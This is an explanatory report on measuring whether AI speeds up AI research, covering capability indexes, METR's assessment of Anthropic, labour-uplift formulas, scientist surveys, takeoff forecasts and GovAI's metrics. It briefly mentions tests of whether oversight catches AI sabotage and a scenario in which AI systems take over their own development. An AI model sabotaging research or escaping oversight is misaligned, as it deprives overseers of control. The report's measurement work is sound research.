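With such records, a laboratory could tell whether extra experiments were producing larger efficiency gains. Suppose it runs 1,000 experiments in one quarter and adopts improvements that make training 30% more efficient. Two quarters later, it runs three times as many experiments and gains 33%, so software efficiency is growing only about 9% faster. If research compute also grew, agents may have contributed nothing to the difference. To measure the agents' contribution, the laboratory could give randomly chosen teams a larger budget for agents and keep their compute the same.

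One Anthropic project shows why records should include the scale of a result. In work published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

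Few published records connect effort and results this clearly. By the project's own score, the agents did four times as well as the researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Someone who saw only a log of the small-scale experiments would have judged the project an almost complete success.

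## Capability indexes and the evidence of acceleration

A laboratory's records can show that its people and agents are doing more, but not whether its models are improving faster. To measure that, a forecaster has to put models from several years on the same scale, and no single benchmark stays useful for that long.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark scores much as modern IQ tests combine questions of different difficulty. It rests on this formula:

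score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%. On a harder benchmark, the newer model scores 27% and the newest scores 73%. Each step is a gain of two units, so the newest model is four units ahead of the oldest, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI does this calculation for all models and benchmarks at once by finding the values of C, D and a that best fit the scores.

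It then shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These two values are a convention, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, and GPT-5's higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it hasn't released.

### Testing for a change of slope

If models gain the same number of points every year, a plot of their scores against time is a straight line. Acceleration makes the line steeper or bends it upwards. But a flexible curve can always fit past scores at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compares how well eight curves predict scores that were not used to fit them.

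For the ECI, the researchers compared curves ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on models released in the following six months. They then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the test. Because a company can seem to speed up just by releasing models more often, they also prepared the data in four ways, and their main conclusions held in all four.

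| Metric | Faster than one straight line since 2023? |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, in doublings | Yes |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| Index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning on unusual problems | No |

For the three metrics that sped up, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, on any one metric, several curves that keep getting steeper, such as a hyperbola, predicted about as well. The choice matters for forecasting because two straight lines imply steady progress at a new rate, while a hyperbola implies explosive progress.

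WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. Its scores cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in the rate of progress would be hard to detect. The other three metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics, so progress on work that is harder to check automatically may not have sped up.

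This acceleration began in 2024, when AI could do little to help its developers. In METR's trial the following spring, AI still slowed programmers down. A capability index can therefore start rising faster because of a new training method, without AI speeding up AI research.

OpenAI's models seem to account for most of the change. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at each company's best ECI scores separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's best scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

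### Whether the points are equal

A forecaster who says that progress has doubled in speed assumes that ten points near the top of the scale are as big an improvement as ten points lower down. This may not be true, because the size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. Researchers use that curve by convention, and other curves can fit the same scores about as well but would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. The formula also assumes that benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and sharpness, which is only roughly true.

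People design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so a new generation of tests could make the index rise faster even if models were improving at the old rate. The ECI and the time horizon could share such distortions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend on the scale used. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This increase is larger than all the earlier progress when measured in hours, but only about half as large as the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 when measured in doublings.

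Ranking models doesn't require knowing how much improvement a point represents, and neither does comparing two companies' speed over the same stretch of the scale. If one company takes ten months to get from 130 to 140 and the other takes five, the second was faster over that stretch. Comparing a company's current speed with its past speed is riskier, because its old and new models occupy different parts of the scale, where a point may represent different amounts of improvement.

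No fixed distortion of the scale explains both accelerations, because they began at different scores. If each point represented a smaller improvement above a certain score, every company's line would steepen on reaching that score. OpenAI's line steepened in 2024, when leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 130. Anthropic's line passed through the same scores without a visible change and steepened more than a year later, at higher scores. A change in the benchmarks could still explain both accelerations.

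A laboratory could also measure how index points relate to compute by training models of several sizes with unchanged methods and counting how many doublings of compute each ten-point gain takes. If the number were the same across the whole index, forecasters of effective compute could treat all points as equal.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access to much more than public scores when it looked for acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers, AI use, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model.

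METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place these models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date on which most of Anthropic's employees got access.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data and redact anything that wasn't public. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

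METR published its conclusions on 5 November. The table gives growth since October 2025 as a multiple of growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

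The overall judgement also draws on evidence other than the AECI, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with it.

"Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent slope in METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. Cunningham and colleagues used 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of training compute. If the same ratio holds for the AECI and for software, effective compute grows tenfold a year at 15 points a year and almost ninetyfold at 29.

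The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which affects how far apart the models are on the scale. When METR varied that assumption, it got the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range shows how much the problem of unequal points can affect the estimate. Every alternative still shows acceleration, though the lowest shows very little.

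METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress. If its models had been gaining 21 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. The second is that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores the misleading ones. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 probably lowered the figure too, because it falls within the earlier period and raises the rate that METR used for comparison.

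### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Suppose Anthropic is improving exactly twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the company would be improving 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Reading METR's headline as "AI has doubled Anthropic's speed" therefore somewhat overstates AI's effect.

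METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a straight line from October 2025 onwards. As AI's contribution grew, the line should have kept getting steeper, unless the other factors happened to fade at about the same rate. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which doesn't require that coincidence. The public scores are too few and too noisy to show whether the acceleration was constant or increased over time.

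Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share of the acceleration either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but that researchers saw "signs of life."

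METR's finding about training compute also leaves out the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers experiment compute a likely driver of the acceleration. If experiments use most of Anthropic's research and development compute, as they reportedly did at OpenAI in 2024, METR has ruled out only the smaller part of that compute as a driver. More chips for experiments could also explain why researchers try more ideas.

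Readers can check only some of this. METR's graph includes several unreleased models under labels such as "Model 4," so anyone can fit other lines to the scores. The late-2025 change also appears in Epoch AI's public index. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, saying the details could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so readers have to take that figure on trust. It also includes the analysis behind METR's conclusion, repeated in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that there is no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

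Access to all the evidence might not resolve the question. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### A jump, a steeper line or a late start

Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, scored far above earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* links this jump to leaked information about a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus series. If the extra size produced the jump, later models might return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would exaggerate the jump.

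At first, a one-time jump can easily look like a change of slope. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 7. After a year, the total gain is 22 points instead of 15, which looks like an acceleration by a factor of about 1.5. After two years, it is 37 points instead of 30, a factor of only about 1.2. If the slope had really changed, this factor would not shrink.

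The unreleased models are important for distinguishing a lasting change from a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change, but argues that the internal models rule this out. METR also thinks the newer models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

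The trend could have both jumped and steepened. With help from Claude Opus 5.5, dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope. The new slope was 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or 1.69 times if it began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview. On this reading, progress in Anthropic's models has sped up, but by less than METR's main analysis suggests. This fits the data no worse than a single bend in the line does, though the points are few and their errors large, so the comparison is uncertain.

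The measured rate of improvement also depends on which models are compared. The recent Opus models gain about 35 points a year and the Mythos models 27 to 29, by dprkay's calculation. This difference can't last long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may have been training its Opus models on the outputs of Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly.

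nostalgebraist has a different explanation for the late-2025 change. Large-scale training of reasoning models doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024, and the same thing may have happened at Anthropic a year later. The frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. Each company did so once, and nobody thought that coding agents had caused the first acceleration, because they weren't good enough then. If this is right, METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with an unusually slow period.

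This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the gains would have to come from scaling up that kind of training rather than introducing it. OpenAI's models provide a partial test of whether AI is now the main cause of Anthropic's gains. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so if AI is the main cause, OpenAI's models should be speeding up for a second time. nostalgebraist sees no second speedup, but OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its people worked before June 2026, and an effect on finished models may take months to appear.

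All of these readings are harder to tell apart when benchmark scores are near their ceiling. In the ECI formula, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions can greatly change a strong model's ECI score. New benchmarks restore some precision, but dprkay suspects that they tend to make the trend more linear, because people design them in response to the latest models.

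METR's figure applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. This limits its relevance to AI research less than its relevance to the wider economy, because much of AI research consists of writing code and improving scores. But METR's tests of judgement and the TASTE results suggest that models have improved much less at choosing what to work on.

### Anthropic's threshold

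Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than more compute or other inputs.

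In its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of this sort of partial acceleration, in which AI speeds up research substantially before automating it fully.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating and missing some of the models' gains. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible.

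Brinsa also reports that METR used the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR thought the public report would have been more informative if it had put the acceleration at about two instead of below two. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how close the company was to its threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the overall acceleration.

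Published estimates rose during the autumn to METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz cites a figure of at least 1.5 from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, and one of about 1.7 from the documentation for a later Haiku model. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it.

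The wording partly supports Cotra's reading, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and find AI a plausible cause. The first condition is less clearly met, because it refers to the fastest rate Anthropic sustained, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress may have been slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.6.

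## From time saved to faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace at which a company's models improve, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as fast, because part of the improvement comes from larger training runs and researchers need chips as well as time to find better methods. A forecaster can use two short formulas that account for both factors to convert METR's acceleration into a labour uplift, or a staff survey into an acceleration. The results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested well.

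### From faster models to faster researchers

Let s be the share of growth in effective compute that used to come from software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall growth becomes a times as fast, software progress has to become x times as fast:

x = (a − 1 + s) / s

For example, suppose effective compute doubled ten times over some period, five times from software and five from training compute. To progress twice as fast, a laboratory needs 20 doublings in the same length of time. Training compute still supplies five, so software has to supply 15, three times as many as before. If software had supplied two-thirds of the growth instead, x would be 2.5. The formula assumes that every doubling of effective compute raises capability by the same amount, whether it comes from software or training compute.

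Suppose that labour and research compute count equally and that σ is 1 (a Cobb-Douglas relationship). Software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of research compute. If research compute stays on its old trend, labour uplift has to be x², which is 6.25 when x is 2.5 and 9 when x is 3. If σ were 0.5, research effort could at most double, so no labour uplift would be enough for either value of x.

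The square applies to researchers who work faster. A company would need about 21 to 39 times as many people to get the same effect by hiring, assuming λ is 0.6 to allow for duplicated work.

These figures hold only at the moment when progress speeds up. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help to maintain the new pace. Suppose software efficiency used to triple each year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. After six months it has grown fourfold instead of 1.7-fold, so it is 2.3 times as high as it would have been. With a β of 0.25, the labour uplift needed to maintain the pace rises from 6.25 to about 9 after six months and about 14 after a year. With a β of 1, the required uplift is about 32 after six months.

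### Cotra's estimate

In November 2026, Cotra used this argument to infer how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. METR had found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Cotra assumed software progress was two to three times as fast, a range that allows for some doubt about the size of the acceleration and how much of it was due to AI. Squaring that range gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Cotra raised this to perhaps 10 because Anthropic had kept up the faster pace for several months while its human workforce grew at about the old rate. On this view, Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research as much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

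The estimate changes a lot with its inputs. The table shows the labour uplift that the formulas give before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption | Software supplied half of growth | Software supplied two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Progress twice as fast, all because of AI | 9 | 6.3 |
| Twice as fast, 80% of the increase because of AI | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 1.4 times as fast, all because of AI | 3.2 | 2.6 |
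| Twice as fast, research compute raised in step with uplift | 3 | 2.5 |

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. If software supplies half of growth, that acceleration means software progress is only 1.8 times as fast, and the estimated labour uplift falls from 9 to 3.2. A moderate difference in the acceleration of benchmark scores therefore changes the estimate of labour uplift nearly threefold.

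AI's share of the acceleration matters almost as much. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, then even without AI, Anthropic would have been improving 1.2 times as fast as before. If software supplies half of growth, that means software progress would have been 1.4 times as fast. AI then only has to raise it from 1.4 to 3, a factor of 2.1, which gives 4.6 when squared.

The last row concerns research compute, which Cotra's calculation keeps on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. If labour and research compute both rise 2.5-fold above trend, software progress is 2.5 times as fast, with no squaring. Tadepalli calculates that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration. This objection is based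 on Anthropic's incentives. The company's compute records would show whether it acted on them, but outsiders don't have those records.

People also disagree about whether labour and compute count equally. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, and attributes two-thirds of progress to software. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and says the choice makes a big difference. Others have reached very different figures.

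| Source of the conversion | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, labour exponent 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Greenblatt, labour exponent 0.55 | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Model, by Greenblatt's account | About 8 |
| Greenblatt, labour exponent 0.3 | 21 |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | About 40 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 4 and estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate, at least if Anthropic meant that everyone worked faster at everything. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. The labour exponent would have to be about 0.25 for a doubling to require an uplift of 40.

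The staff's latest figure, an uplift of 12, therefore implies that overall progress is 2.9 times as fast with Greenblatt's main exponents but only 1.6 times as fast with the exponent of 0.25.

### Does the match with the staff's figure confirm the estimate?

Cotra's inferred uplift of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. This agreement would be strong evidence if the two numbers came from separate sources and the calculation could easily have given a very different number.

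The sources overlap because METR drew partly on employee surveys and about 15 interviews, as Lorica notes. The roughly twofold acceleration comes largely from benchmark scores, which don't depend on what staff believe, but the surveys and interviews may have shaped METR's judgement of how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that judgement, so readers can't tell how much weight the staff's views had.

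The calculation could also match almost any survey, because reasonable inputs give results from about 2.5 to more than 30. If the staff meant that their current tasks would take 12 times as long without AI, that corresponds to an uplift in value of about 4.8 in the earlier example. This agrees just as well with the 4.6 in the table, which is the result when 80% of the increase is attributed to AI. The match shows that a large uplift is compatible with METR's findings, but it is weak evidence that the uplift is 10 rather than 4.

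A randomised trial at Anthropic would be a better check, since it would measure labour uplift without using either benchmark trends or people's impressions.

### When part of the work stays slow

A forecaster can also start from individual tasks. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest no faster, the old week's work takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 weeks, so researchers work 3.6 times as fast. If labour and research compute count equally, software progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. If software supplies half of growth, models improve about 1.4 times as fast overall.

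To reach Cotra's uplift of 10 in this way, AI would have to eliminate at least 90% of the time the old week's work took. According to Anthropic's figures for August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development and at least collaborating on more than 90%. As a rough comparison, if people spent no time on the 26%, did another 64% ten times as fast, and got no help with the last 10%, their uplift would be about 6. If collaboration made the 64% only three times as fast, their uplift would be about 3.

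An uplift of 10 could still be right. The models that staff were using by October were probably better, and researchers can shift towards projects that consist mostly of work that AI speeds up. Shifting helps only if the new projects are nearly as useful as the ones they replace.

### More ideas than anyone can test

For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain who work outside the AI companies. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is an uplift of about 1.2 on old tasks.

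They put most of this time back into research, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Some 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If checking takes a quarter of the seven hours saved, the uplift drops to about 1.15. Hall points out that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

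The backlog can grow even while discovery speeds up, if scientists test more hypotheses than before but think of new ones even faster. Codreanu and colleagues did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering (interview in Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which could mean more results but fewer important ones.

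AI research is better placed than biology because a computer can run the whole experiment. Codreanu says this of computational fields in general, but notes that they are still limited by access to compute, the cost of large simulations and the need for good data. At an AI company, experiments would wait for chips much as hypotheses in biology wait to be tested. The exponent on research compute in the formulas above allows for this delay, and a laboratory could check the exponent by recording how long experiments wait as agents propose more of them.

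Time saved on common tasks may also be a poor guide to gains on the tasks that limit progress. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific use of it. They warn that gains on some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks still hold it back. Even so, 98% of the scientists in their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

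In Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists estimated what would happen if scientists made full use of what AI can already do. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a research project, with a median of 38%. Research output would rise to 1.96 times its old level in computer science and 2.02 times in statistics.

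If researchers hand over 49% of their hours to AI and use the freed time for more of the same work, their output rises 1.96-fold. The computer science estimate is therefore close to what this simple conversion from hours to output gives. Under the first table's assumptions, an uplift of 1.96 would make overall AI progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. However, work at an AI company differs from academic computer science, and the company's staff have stronger models.

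Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument is compatible with a large acceleration inside AI laboratories. It mainly gives reason to expect a delay between better models and their effects elsewhere.

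Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about how people measure self-improvement matter more for converting time saved into faster progress. Most evaluations use tasks whose results are easy to verify, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. If such work makes up a fifth of a researcher's job and AI doesn't speed it up, labour uplift cannot exceed 5, however good AI becomes at the rest. If AI companies can make most of their progress on problems with clear scores, that fifth may shrink without AI getting better at open-ended research.

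### Earlier forecasts

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the speed-up from AI at each stage of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over their own development during 2027. Its *progress multiplier* is the number of weeks a leading laboratory would need, without post-2024 AI, to make the software progress it makes in one week with that AI. The multiplier excludes growth in training compute, so it corresponds to the speed-up of software progress and not to METR's acceleration.

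They forecast a multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder, an AI system that codes as well as a company's best engineer but much faster and in many copies. The multiplier rises to 25 for a system that can do the same for all AI research, 250 for one vastly better at research than any human, and 2,000 for one much better than people at every kind of mental work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. Their best guess is that overall research progress would be only 5 times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would have to discuss the results and choose what to try next. Even 5 is high by the simple bottleneck calculation, which gives that result only if coding used to take up about 81% of the research cycle. To reach it, a laboratory would probably also have to change how it organises research.

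By the same measure, METR's central estimates imply that AI now makes Anthropic's software progress about twice as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI 2027 team (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates that AI has sped up overall progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the team's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

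Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. This fits Greenblatt's guess in the spring that labour uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, which the formula converts to overall progress 1.18 times as fast. METR's estimate of 1.7 would require an uplift of about 3.7, so either uplift more than doubled in about half a year, Greenblatt's guess was too low, or METR's estimate is too high. METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of 1.3, so its measurement doesn't rule out the top of Greenblatt's range.

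Lifland and colleagues have changed their forecasts substantially because of this evidence. They now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their methods keeps only the simulations in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which gives a median arrival date of February 2027. Such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining simulations are unusual, and the forecast depends on whatever they happen to have in common.

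When Lifland and colleagues also required simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than most simulations that met the first requirement had shown. Extrapolating from the uplift reported by AI company staff gives a date of mid-2028, but Lifland and colleagues caution that staff may overstate the uplift.

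## Why the measurements are hard to keep consistent, and who could collect them

The AI 2027 team moved its forecast to later dates because of one additional figure, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Quarterly measurements would help forecasters much more, but only if each one measured the same thing as the last.

### What changes between readings

Testers have to keep replacing their benchmarks because benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models reach the top of the scale. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years. If models gain 5 points a quarter on an old test and 8 on its replacement, testers can check whether progress has sped up by running both tests on the same models, but they have to start before the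 old test saturates.

The tasks researchers give to AI also change. If an agent completes half of its two-hour tasks in January and half of its eight-hour tasks in July, its success rate is the same in both months, although it has improved a lot.

Few researchers at the leading laboratories still work without AI, and METR's second trial showed how unwilling people are to give it up. Instead of comparing each model with working without AI, a laboratory can compare it with the previous model and multiply the results, but small errors then build up. For example, if four models in a row each make researchers 1.2 times as fast, the total gain is 2.07-fold, but if each trial measures 1.14, the calculated total is 1.69-fold.

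Jobs and tools change as well. Chan and colleagues point out that a survey can miss the gain from automating a task once researchers no longer consider it part of their job. Someone who used to spend five hours a week fixing crashed experiments may not think to mention it a year after agents took over that work. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents because tools are changing quickly. If coverage rose from 70% to 90%, recorded use would grow by 29% even if actual use stayed the same.

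Compute usually grows over the same period. If a laboratory doubles both its chips and its use of agents, and then finds improvements 1.5 times as fast, its totals can't show which change caused the speedup.

Finally, a gain in capability can be measured only after a company trains a model, so the timing of training runs affects the measured pace. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Suppose the model would have come out four months after the previous one and scored 10 points higher, a rate of 30 points a year. A six-week delay would lower the measured rate to about 22 points a year, even if research continued at full speed.

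In this case, research may slow down too. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more. A capability index could not separate the effect of these moves from that of the delay. Someone who saw only that the capability teams were shrinking might conclude that AI had replaced the people who left them.

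### Reasons to overstate and to understate

AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate how much AI speeds up their research. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results on research tests because they help with marketing and recruiting, and perhaps to leave out weak ones. But a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A trial comparing AI working alone with people working with AI could be awkward for a company whatever the result. If AI alone does better, the public may worry about jobs or loss of control. If people with AI do much better, the company's claims about autonomous agents look weaker.

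These incentives get stronger when a measure triggers action. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider longer AI timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Suppose AI has automated 60% of the tasks on a laboratory's list, but those tasks used to take only 45% of researchers' time. The laboratory is above the threshold if it counts tasks and below it if it counts time. Both methods are reasonable, so it can choose the one it prefers.

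A company can also change the threshold. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues described Anthropic's threshold as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. The July version sets it at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. Suppose progress averaged 12 points a year in the earlier period and the fastest sustained rate was 18. The first threshold would be 24 points a year and the second 36, so a company gaining 29 would have crossed only the first. The new wording may be better, but anyone following the series needs results under both definitions.

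A company could reduce the temptation by publishing its definitions before it has the results. It could also pay an outside organisation to collect the data with a standard method, as Chan and colleagues suggest for staff surveys.

### GovAI's fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the GovAI paper by Chan and colleagues, is the most complete published plan for collecting such data. It covers both the speed of AI research and human oversight of it, so only some of its 14 metrics are useful for forecasting. Its experimental metrics come from tests, its survey metrics from questions to staff, its operational metrics from records of daily work, and its organisational metrics from information about staff, spending and rules. The paper rates how feasible and how commercially or politically sensitive each metric is, but doesn't give costs in money.

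| Group | Metric | Use in a forecast | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks | Early sign of what AI could take over | High | Low |
| Experimental | Trials of AI, people, and both together | AI's contribution to research effort | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Little | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
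| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Little | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Gains in compute efficiency | Software progress and r | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Labour uplift | High | Low |
| Survey | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | AI's role in choosing research | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | Researchers' use of time | Labour uplift and remaining bottlenecks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
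| Operational | Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Quality of AI's contribution | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
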